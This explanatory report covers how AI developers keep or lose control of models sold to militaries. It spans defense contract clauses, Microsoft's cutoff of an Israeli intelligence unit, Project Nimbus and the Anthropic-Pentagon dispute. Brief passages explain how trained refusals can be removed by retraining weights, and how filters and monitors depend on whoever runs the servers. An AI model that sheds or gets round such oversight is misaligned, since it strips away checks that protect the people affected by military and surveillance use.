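# Usage Restrictions and Termination Rights in Defense and Intelligence AI Contracts

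## How a developer keeps or loses control of a model under a defense contract

Companies that build large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots and coding agents, now sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Military customers use the models to summarize reports, write software and, in at least one campaign, propose targets. The developer usually includes a usage policy in the contract, which lists prohibited uses of the model. It may also ask for an audit right, which lets it see records or other evidence of how the customer uses the model, and a cutoff right, which lets it suspend or end service.

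Governments have reasons to resist these controls. Commanders need to know that a tool they plan around will work when they need it, and officials who answer to courts and elected leaders see no reason to let a supplier choose which lawful orders its product can be used to carry out. Developers reply that their models make mistakes and can be misused, and that they should be able to keep a model from being used for work it does badly or should not do at all. In early 2026 the disagreement became a public fight between the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

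A developer's control over a model depends on what the contract entitles it to do and on what it can physically do once the model runs on someone else's computers. These are easy to confuse in a dispute. A company can have a clear right that it has no means to exercise, or be able to shut the model off without having the right to do so.

### The parties and the network

Up to four parties take part in a sale. The developer trains the model. A cloud host owns the data centers where the model runs. A prime contractor holds the contract with the agency and may supply another company's model within its own product. The agency pays for the model and uses it. One company can fill several of these roles, and a developer can sell to the same agency through different channels.

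Anthropic supplied the military both directly and through another company. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a two-year prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon's AI office awarded directly to Anthropic in July 2025. Separately, Claude reached military users inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the data company Palantir. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that nobody can judge whether a developer's "red lines" are enforceable without knowing which of these structures applies. A developer that signs with the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model is part of another company's platform.

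Many of these sales involve a classified network, a government computer network for secret information that is separated from the public internet. Users need a security clearance and a job-related reason for access, and data enter and leave only through controlled transfers. Ordinary business customers send their requests over the internet to a language model on servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can see and refuse them. But a copy of the model can run inside a classified network, and then neither the requests nor the answers reach the developer.

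Whether a developer keeps control of a model in a classified environment depends on who administers the machines. A developer with cleared staff can in principle run its own service inside a classified cloud, and OpenAI has described a similar arrangement.

### Four means of control

The contract is the most obvious means of control, and on paper it applies wherever the model runs. In practice, enforcing a usage policy requires someone who notices a breach and has legal standing to complain of it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, calls the company's policy "just a contractual limitation" and states that Anthropic has never used it to exert command over a customer. Anthropic was rebutting the charge that it wanted a veto over military operations, but its description of what a contract term can do by itself seems right. Contract terms also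 bind only the parties who signed them. If a prime contractor leaves the developer's restrictions out of its agreement with the agency, the developer may have a promise from the prime contractor but none from the agency.

A developer can also train a model so that it tends to decline certain requests. Because this tendency is part of the model, it works on any network without anyone operating it, but the developer cannot adjust it after delivery without supplying a new version. Refusals also depend on the words of a request, which may reveal little about its purpose. An analyst who asks a model to match two lists of names could be planning a holiday rota or a surveillance program. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, can retrain it until the refusals weaken or disappear. Refusals also block some legitimate work, which is why Anthropic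 trained its Claude Gov versions for national-security customers to handle classified material that a standard Claude might decline.

Filters and monitors are separate programs that run beside the model. A typical filter is a classifier, a smaller model that scores each request or answer for signs of a forbidden use and blocks those above some threshold. A monitor keeps logs and alerts a human reviewer. These tools can catch patterns that the model would miss when judging one request at a time, such as ten thousand harmless-looking queries from one account in a night, and their operator can update them in hours. Whoever runs the servers, whether the developer, a prime contractor or an agency, decides whether to install the filters, what threshold to set and who reads the alerts. Anthropic told the court that once Claude supports military operations through a partner's platform, the company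 can neither operate nor access the system.

The developer's last means of control is supply. If it runs the service, it can stop answering requests, but if it has handed over a working copy, the customer can keep using that copy and the developer can only withhold repairs, technical support and the next model. Withholding these works slowly, but it gives the developer some leverage because a year-old model is already behind, and a customer that expects to want the next version has a reason to stay on good terms.

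The developer also cannot covertly regain control through new versions. According to Anthropic, the government puts every model through several layers of testing and approval before operational use. A developer that hid a new restriction in an update would have to get it past those tests, and the agency could keep the version it had.

### What an audit right would need

Of the developer's three possible rights, the audit right depends most on the customer's cooperation. Software vendors have long used audit clauses, mainly to check whether a customer has installed more copies than it paid for, and federal purchasing rules allow them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, changes parts of vendors' license terms through a standard clause, *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023). Under this clause, a vendor keeps any existing right to audit,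 but the vendor pays for the audit, any discrepancy leads at most to an invoice, and the agency owes nothing on a disputed invoice until the dispute ends. The audit provision covers payment and gives a vendor no procedure for finding out what an agency did with the software.

An audit of *use* on a classified network would need much more, starting with reliable records. Somebody inside the network must log requests and answers, tie them to a user and a task, keep them long enough, and protect them from alteration by the people under review. Recording the task is important because a log of prompts alone might show that an analyst asked for a summary of someone's travel, but not whether a court had authorized the inquiry.

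Auditing a model's use on a classified network requires both a security clearance and access to the particular program. Anthropic reports that it holds Top Secret clearances for its facilities and staff after an 18-month vetting process, which meets the first requirement. But a clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets, and the agency still decides who needs to know about each program. The contract would therefore have to name the auditors, or a way of choosing them, and oblige the agency to give them access. It would also have to specify what they may report, because a cleared engineer who finds a violation may have no lawful way to describe it to the uncleared executives who decide whether to invoke the contract. The contract could let auditors tell those executives only whether the agency is "compliant" or "not compliant", without the underlying facts. Or it could assign the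 audit to an inspector general or another cleared body that both sides trust.

The auditor also needs a standard to apply. Tillipman shows how much a single word can matter in discussing a term, published by OpenAI, under which its system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. If the contract doesn't define "domestic surveillance", the parties can dispute whether it includes personal information that turns up as a by-product of a broader task, and an auditor could not settle that dispute even with perfect logs. Where a prime contractor sits between the agency and the developer, the access right has to appear in both the prime contractor's contract with the agency and its license from the developer.

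The government has a serious objection to outside audits. A log of an intelligence unit's queries to a language model reveals what the unit is interested in, and each outsider who reads it adds to the risk of a leak. An agency might reasonably prefer its own inspectors, but the developer would then have to rely on the agency's account of its own use, roughly as it would without an audit right.

### Who may end the contract

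US procurement law favors the government, which may terminate a contract "for convenience" if it judges that doing so serves its interest, even when the contractor is not at fault. Anthropic lists this power among the tools the Pentagon could have used against it instead of a national-security designation. It cites paragraph (l) of FAR 52.212-4, the standard clause for commercial products in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Anthropic also lists termination for cause after a breach, orders to stop work and directed changes within the general scope of a contract. A contractor whose contract is terminated for convenience can file a settlement proposal. Rules proposed in June 2026 would cut the time for filing it from a year to 90 days, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026).

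The standard clauses give the contractor no matching right to end the contract. Under paragraph (i) of the Disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, a contractor that thinks the agency has broken the contract must generally keep working. The codified wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *52.233-1 Disputes*, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance of this contract, pending final resolution" of the dispute, and to comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the agency official who manages the contract. The commercial clause, 52.212-4, has its own disputes paragraph, (d), which GSA's license clause cites for the same duty.

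The duty to continue performance covers different disputes depending on which version of paragraph (i) the contract uses. The basic version covers claims "arising under" the contract, while Alternate I covers claims "arising under or relating to" it. Under the FAR's *33.213 Obligation to continue performance* (2026), a claim arises under a contract if some clause other than the Disputes clause provides the relief the claimant seeks. A claim that no such clause can resolve only relates to the contract.

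A developer's complaint about a prohibited use could easily fall into the wider class, because usage policies forbid things but seldom give a contracting officer a way to grant the developer anything. A developer whose contract has only the basic version could then argue that paragraph (i) does not oblige it to keep serving an agency that has broken the policy. But if the developer stops and turns out to be wrong, it has itself breached the contract. The agency may then terminate for cause and count the episode against the developer when deciding whether it is a "responsible" supplier for the next award.

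For defense work, the argument may not be available. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, reprinted as of January 2026 in CustomsMobile's *233.215 Contract clauses* (2026), tells contracting officers to use Alternate I for aircraft, missile systems, naval vessels and related electronic systems, and whenever they determine that continued performance is vital to national security. A contracting officer who buys a model for military operations would have little trouble making that determination. According to Hogan Lovells, the June 2026 proposals would revise the Disputes clause itself so that all other contractors must also keep performing during disputes arising under or relating to the contract.

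Anyone relying on these clauses has to check their date, because the government spent 2025 and 2026 rewriting the whole FAR. In the first phase, agencies adopted new text part by part through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the codified rules. The Department of Energy's *Part 33* (2025), which covers disputes, renumbers the sections and changes "shall" to "must" but keeps both versions of paragraph (i). The second phase is formal rulemaking. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's running guide, lists a first set of proposed rules on June 23 and a second on September 18, which includes Part 12 on commercial purchases. A final set is still due in 2026. Until final rules take effect, two contracts signed in the same month by different agencies may contain differently worded clauses, and the wording in the signed contract is what counts.

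### License terms under GSA's clause

The standard licenses that developers use with most customers often let the vendor cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Paragraph (w)(1)(iv) of GSA's clause, however, forbids the supplier or licensor to "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights, except as the government contract permits. A vendor that believes the agency is in breach must pursue a claim under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal law, and must keep performing in the meantime.

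Under the exception, a cutoff right can remain in force if the parties negotiate it into the government contract, but probably not if it appears only in the vendor's standard license, because the clause overrides conflicting license terms.

Under other paragraphs of the clause, the vendor may revise its license unilaterally after award only if the change is not material, and any change to the government's rights or obligations is material by definition. A developer that tightens its usage policy for all customers therefore cannot apply the change to an agency already under contract unless the agency agrees. It also cannot expect a court to order the agency to stop a use the developer objects to, because the clause allows injunctions against the United States only where a statute explicitly provides for them.

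The clause has stayed the same while the FAR changed around it. A related GSA clause for purchases under other parts of the FAR, *552.232-78 Commercial Supplier Agreements* (2018), contains the same ban on unilateral suspension in the June 13, 2026 edition. Both are GSA rules, so they govern purchases through GSA's contracts, and the Pentagon need not include them in contracts it writes itself. In 2026, GSA separately proposed a more far-reaching clause specific to AI.

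For over thirty years, Congress has directed agencies by statute to buy commercial products where practicable. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade groups filed in support of Anthropic, stresses that the statutes also favor commercial *terms*, to which agencies should add only clauses that the law requires or that match standard commercial practice. Usage policies are among the most standard commercial terms in this industry. The statutes therefore help a developer show that its restrictions are normal, but they do not oblige an agency to accept any particular term, and Anthropic itself accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate what it likes.

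### Agreements outside the rulebook

Much of the above may not apply to the most controversial contracts. The Pentagon can also buy outside the FAR through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created for research, prototypes and related work. Anthropic's $200 million agreement of July 2025 was one. According to Tillipman, the Pentagon's guide states that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements. The parties may include the Act's procedures or FAR-style clauses, but they do not have to. They have only the termination rights, remedies and forum for disputes that they negotiated, within the limits of federal law.

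This has both advantages and disadvantages for a developer. It can ask for terms that the standard clauses would deny it, such as a right to suspend service within a day of a suspected breach, or a neutral arbiter. But it also starts without the protections that an ordinary contractor gets by default. If the agreement has no provision for violations by the agency, the developer cannot use the usual claims process. The result depends on bargaining power, and a customer that can switch to a rival developer has plenty of it.

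Tillipman doubts that even a strong termination right would give developers the control they want. Termination withdraws the technology altogether, so it can't block a single forbidden use while the contract continues, and by the time a developer exercises the right, the use has already happened. The government may also refuse to stop using the model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would invoke "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The report described intentions during a dispute, and no court had tested them, but a developer negotiating a termination right has to allow for that possibility.

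### One suspicion, three routes

Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids customers from compiling files in bulk on people inside the United States, and a reporter tells the company that an office in a defense agency is using its model to do that. How the developer delivered the model determines what it can find out and what it can do in response.

**The developer runs the service itself.** Its staff can search the logs for the agency's accounts, but if the service handles classified work, only cleared staff may do so, and the contract may limit which logs the company keeps. They might find, for example, forty thousand requests in a week, all built on one template, each with a name, an address and a list of purchases. This pattern is suggestive, but staff can't tell from it whether the names belong to Americans or whether a judge approved the inquiry. They can ask the agency, which may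 answer that the work is lawful and the details are secret.

The developer can still block the template with a filter or suspend the account that afternoon. Either step takes minutes, but the legal position is harder. If the contract expressly lets the developer suspend service for a suspected breach, it can do so and argue afterward. If the contract follows the standard clauses, the orderly course is to keep the service running and submit a written claim asking the contracting officer, who works for the agency the developer is accusing, to interpret the usage policy. Under the Department of Energy text, which follows the governmentwide model, an officer who receives a certified money claim above $100,000 has 60 days to decide it or name a date for deciding. A claim for interpretation alone has no such simple deadline. A contractor that disagrees with the decision then has 90 days to appeal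 to an administrative board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The usual remedy is money, but the developer's loss is hard to quantify when a customer compiles files on strangers.

The contract determines whether blocking only the template counts as suspending the government's rights. If the contract promises the agency any lawful use but also lets the developer run its own filters, Tillipman considers it unresolved which provision controls.

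**A prime contractor runs the model on a closed network.** The developer's own systems show nothing, so the reporter's call may be the only evidence it ever gets. The developer can write to the prime contractor, whose engineers may have access to the logs but may not be free to describe them. The contractor's business also depends on keeping the agency satisfied. The prime contractor or the agency controls any filters.

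The developer's contract is with the prime contractor, so its legal remedies are against that company. It can allege a breach of the license, demand a certificate that the prohibited use is not taking place, and terminate the license if the terms allow. None of this stops the copy already running. But termination would force the prime contractor to find a substitute model or risk default, because it still owes the agency performance under its own contract. The developer cannot bring the dispute to the contracting officer in its own name, because the Disputes clause provides for claims by "the Contractor". It would have to persuade the prime contractor to bring a complaint against their shared customer. If the agency bought through GSA, the ban on unilateral suspension may also apply to the developer, because it covers a "licensor" as well as a supplier.

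The developer still controls what it delivers next. It can decline to supply the successor model or to send engineers when something breaks. Refusing may push the agency to negotiate within months, but it will not immediately stop the agency's use of the current model.

**The customer holds downloadable weights.** Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, under a license that may or may not restrict use. The agency copies the file to its network and runs the model on its own machines. The developer may not know that the agency uses the model until a reporter asks about it. It has no customer account to examine and no prime contractor to contact, and an audit right in a public license would be of little use if the agency declined to confirm that it has the file.

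An agency that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer trained in. The developer cannot suspend service, because the agency runs its own copy. It can send a letter alleging breach of the license, and perhaps sue, but it cannot see how the agency uses the model and probably could not prove a breach. Stricter terms on the next release do not affect the copy the agency already has, and if the developer also publishes that release openly, the agency can download it like anyone else.

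## Microsoft's cutoff of an Israeli intelligence unit and the Nimbus contract

In August 2025, reporters accused Unit 8200, the Israeli military's rough counterpart to the US National Security Agency, of using Microsoft-run servers in ways that broke the company's rules. Seven weeks later, Microsoft cut off part of the unit's service. Google and Amazon sell cloud services to the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus, and according to leaked documents, they agreed never to impose such a cutoff.

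Both cases are mainly about cloud storage, with AI services attached, but they raise the same contract questions as sales of language models.

### The reporting on Unit 8200

The Guardian published the accusation on August 6, 2025, jointly with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The +972 version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025), described a customized area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where the unit kept audio of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. The system started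 running in 2022, and three sources from the unit told the reporters that it had helped officers prepare deadly airstrikes.

*Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian report republished by the Irish Examiner, traces the project to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander at the time. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a data center in the Netherlands.

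After collecting the intercepts, the military used AI to transcribe and translate them and then checked them against its own targeting systems, according to the summary of the investigation in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*. On this account, Microsoft's cloud held and processed the recordings, but Israel's own software proposed targets.

### An inquiry that opened no customer files

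In May 2025, before the cutoff, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken the company's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents after employees raised concerns about earlier press reports. The company admitted that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

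The ministry bought on a standard commercial basis, so Microsoft's ordinary Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct, both public, applied. They require customers to keep human oversight and access controls, and they prohibit using the services in any way that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that prohibition would rule out much of what an army does, yet Microsoft was selling to an army and saw no breach. Microsoft eventually enforced a narrower rule. On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's article, it stated that its standard terms prohibit storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to find out whether that had happened.

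In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on September 25 that nobody had opened the ministry's content. The company promises all its customers that it will not do so in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which contained evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

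Business records of this kind can show how much data a customer stored, where, and which services it used. They are much weaker evidence of what the files contain. At the data rate of an uncompressed phone line, 8,000 terabytes would hold nearly 280 million hours of audio. That volume is consistent with an archive of a whole population's calls, but also with a large collection of drone video. Emails between engineers and the customer might show what was stored, but Microsoft has not published any.

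The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* faults the company for never examining the data. The criticism is accurate, but a cloud host that opens one customer's files because of a newspaper article gives all its other customers a reason to leave. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not reach under its privacy commitments. Leaks provided information that Microsoft could have obtained itself with an audit right.

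Some of the missing information was already inside the company. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior figures worried that staff at the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists, and the inquiry looked at whether some felt torn between the company and the military after the Hamas-led attacks of October 7, 2023. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributed the first review's clean result partly to the fact that "those who knew most told the least".

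Secrecy rules may have played a part as well as loyalty, since one of the five reforms Microsoft announced in June 2026 concerns how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. The others include stricter review of national-security deals before signing and a channel for employees to report suspect uses anonymously. The reforms rely heavily on Microsoft's own staff, and none gives the company a new right to inspect what a customer does.

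### What Microsoft disabled and what it left running

Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. The press identified the unit, which Smith had not named. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In June 2026 it closed the matter with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which states that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including language translation.

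Microsoft cut off certain accounts, but the ministry as a whole kept access to the same kinds of tools. This made the step proportionate and spared parts of the ministry that nobody had accused of anything. It also left a gap, because if another unit translated the same recordings under a different subscription, Microsoft would again have only its business records as evidence.

Accounts differ on whether Microsoft found a breach. According to the Guardian's sources, the company told Israeli officials in the week before the announcement that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service. Microsoft was more careful in public, saying that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, had acted to "ensure compliance", and had given the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms. When Covington finished its work, Microsoft reported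 that the factual findings remained the same. Microsoft could not use the contents of the files to prove misuse, so it stopped the service on partial evidence and left the ministry to make the case for restoring it.

Microsoft's statements list the uses that its terms prohibit but do not quote a clause entitling it to suspend service. Smith relied on the more general idea that Microsoft, as a company, decides what to offer its customers. GSA's license clause would not have let a supplier to the US government suspend service on that basis alone.

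### Where the recordings went

The cutoff probably came too late to deprive Unit 8200 of its archive. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and more than a month before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's request for comment, and in its summary Microsoft attributes the plan only to public reports. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings reached Amazon's cloud.

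The cutoff has since become an issue in a criminal case in the United States. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan, of taking part in the October 7 attacks, and their evidence includes six recordings of calls made that day on two of his phone lines. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, collected 50 such recordings and gave the six to the FBI. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, published in October 2026, a Shin Bet representative told the FBI in writing that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication of the copies. The Yeshiva World reported no ruling.

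This is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that Unit 8200 had prepared for weeks and made extra backups. Perhaps the unit moved only part of its data, or the Shin Bet's files were in a subscription that nobody thought to empty. The originals may also still exist despite the loss of access, and the copies may be usable. But if the Shin Bet's account is right, the cutoff affected evidence about identified phone lines in a deadly attack, which is quite different from the mass surveillance that Microsoft set out to stop. In its public account, Microsoft mentions no period in which the customer could retrieve its files.

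The cutoff ended Microsoft's supply of certain services to the unit and led to new internal controls at the company. It also preceded the departure of the head of Microsoft's Israeli business. There is no public evidence that it stopped the surveillance. A cutoff may be enough for a supplier that only wants to avoid taking part in a practice, but it won't end the practice unless the customer has no alternative. Israel had signed a contract with two other cloud companies four years earlier.

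### The reported terms of Project Nimbus

Nimbus is a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon Web Services build data centers in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies. Nobody has officially published the contract, so outsiders know about it only from press coverage and a later leak.

The basic restriction was largely public from the start. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) cites a Times of Israel report that neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government entities. This rule might only prevent the companies from leaving the market or boycotting a ministry. It does not clearly prevent them from cutting off a customer that breaks the usage policy.

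In autumn 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalized version of the Nimbus contract. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, The Wire's republication of the +972 article, describes the deal as prohibiting Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the Guardian's version, reported that the companies may not suspend or revoke access for such a breach. Another clause, quoted in Breached.Company's *The Winking Mechanism*, entitles Israel to move to the cloud or generate there "any content data they wish".

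Misbar's *'Wink Mechanism'* (2025) reports that Israel worried activists and human rights groups in some European countries would sue the companies or press them to end their business with Israel. The leaked terms also cover cases in which a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company would alert Israel with a coded payment. If it could not legally indicate which country was involved, it would pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. A legal opinion obtained by the Guardian called this a way around US and European secrecy laws.

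Google has publicly described the contract differently. When The Intercept asked about Israeli arms makers' use of Nimbus, a Google spokesperson said the work runs on the company's commercial cloud for ministries "who agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". In the same reply, which appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*, the spokesperson said the contract is not directed at classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Amazon declined to comment.

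Google's statement and the leaked terms can both be true. A ministry can promise to follow a usage policy in a contract that bars the supplier from suspending service if the ministry breaks that promise. The policy would still be a contract term, so Google could complain of a breach or perhaps seek money, but it could not stop the service. The phrase "not directed at" military work also does not amount to a ban on it. The spokesperson declined to answer specific questions, and publishing the suspension clause would resolve most of the uncertainty.

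The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has pressed Google and Amazon since late 2024. EFF reported in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a response without giving a meaningful one. The group later argued that, given Microsoft's example, other cloud companies cannot "pretend that meaningful action is impossible". That argument does not address the contracts. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google and Amazon could do what Microsoft did only by breaking their agreement and accepting the consequences. They could still explain themselves or decline to renew.

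On November 16, 2026, the Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had put 3.5 million photographs on Amazon's cloud to analyze images of Palestinians with facial recognition. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* dates the transfer to early 2024. If that work ran under Nimbus, Amazon would have no contractual power to suspend it, regardless of its own policy.

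### Whether other defense buyers should refuse a cutoff right

An Israeli security official called Microsoft's decision unilateral, and other defense ministries will have noticed how quickly it came. Fifty days after a newspaper article, a military customer lost services it had bought on ordinary terms. Microsoft was under pressure from employees and investors, and IHRB adds that the company was alarmed by its exposure to EU law, which arose because the servers were in Europe. These pressures have little to do with whether the customer needs the service. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concluded that private companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance programs and that governments increasingly rely on those companies.

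A buyer could reasonably conclude that it should never give a supplier such a right. The wording of Microsoft's policy strengthens that view, because a selectively enforced ban on "harm" gives a military customer little idea of what will trigger a cutoff. Israel had reached this conclusion by 2021, long before Microsoft acted, so the cutoff cannot have caused the Nimbus terms, though it did make them look prudent. According to Breached.Company, a weak source, Microsoft lost the Nimbus bid because it refused some of Israel's demands. If this is right, Microsoft gave up a large contract partly to keep its freedom to act.

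The events also show that a customer may lose little in a cutoff. Unit 8200 had warning, reportedly saved most of its data and had another cloud to move to. But storage is easy to replace. A model that analysts have built into their daily work would be harder to replace in seven weeks, so a buyer has better grounds for refusing a cutoff right over a model than over storage.

A contract could offer protection short of outright refusal by requiring notice, limiting any suspension to the service in dispute, and guaranteeing time to retrieve files. A retrieval period might have kept the al-Muhtadi originals accessible, but it would also have guaranteed that the archive survived, which some suppliers would not want.

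The Israeli case is more relevant to foreign governments than to the Pentagon. Israel relied on an American company's servers in the Netherlands, where Israeli law could not compel anyone to keep them running, so a contractual promise was the best protection it could get. The US government buys from companies within its own jurisdiction and has legal powers over them that no Israeli ministry has over Microsoft.

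## Anthropic's two usage restrictions and the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

Under the leaked Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon gave up, before work began, the power to suspend service to enforce their usage policies. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for something similar well after work had begun. It had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions since 2024, and in the fall of 2025 it told the company to remove them. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which it refused to remove on February 26, 2026.

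Lawsuits over what the Pentagon did next have made the negotiation unusually public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, sets out the undisputed facts. The court record also includes three months of emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who negotiated for the Pentagon as under secretary for research and engineering.

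### What Anthropic had already conceded

In 2024 Anthropic offered its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models through Amazon's cloud marketplaces for intelligence agencies and other government customers. It wrote exceptions to its general usage policy that let selected agencies use the models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. It still prohibited disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

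By January 2026 the company permitted much more. The version of its policy that bound the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, according to the California court. The cyber permission is the most striking change, because a military unit that breaks into a foreign network is doing roughly what the 2024 terms had ruled out. Collection also goes beyond the original exception, because it involves gathering new information rather than analyzing what the agency already holds.

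Every version that applied to the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court's statement of facts paraphrases these prohibitions without quoting the contract, so their exact reach is hard to judge. In public, Amodei describes the second as a limit on "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Under that definition, Claude may still propose targets to an officer who decides whether to strike. Amodei also says that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, so the surveillance limit was never meant to cover everything an intelligence agency does.

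Anthropic told the appeals court that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon raised no objection to these limits when it began using Claude Gov. The Pentagon built the models into its operations and expanded their use, and its security agency granted the company a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force. This suggests that the Pentagon found the restrictions tolerable at first, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon had to accept them indefinitely, since a customer may accept terms for early use that it would reject for a tool it plans to give to everyone.

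### The demand and the January 9 memorandum

According to Anthropic, it and the Pentagon began negotiating in September 2025 over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the developer's own policy prohibits it. The clause would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

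Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, in a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued as its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Most of it concerns speed. Hegseth ordered seven projects, each under a single accountable leader. One gives three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models through GenAI.mil, at all classification levels. Another develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not in a statute.

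Hegseth also told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably do what people intend.

The instruction on contracts comes near the end, in a passage that redefines "responsible AI". The Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Hegseth did not define lawful use, say who decides doubtful cases, or specify whether officials had to reopen contracts already in force.

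The memorandum binds Pentagon officials, so a company could still decline to sign. But once Hegseth had ordered the same clause for every supplier, Michael had little room to grant Anthropic an exception. The 30-day rule, however, gave the Pentagon a reason to accommodate Anthropic, because a military that wants each new model within a month depends heavily on the companies that make them.

### The proposal that the Pentagon call Anthropic

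The most contested exchange took place at a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. In a declaration filed in March 2026, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of the company's red lines.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes what is probably the same conversation. Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons, and Amodei's answer outraged him. A defense official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account, in which Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company, but this official placed the meeting in January.

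Anthropic denies that it asked for an approval role in the Pentagon's operational decisions. When Michael later justified the supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier, he wrote that the company had claimed such a role. The California court traced his phrase to the December 4 offer of an exception and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

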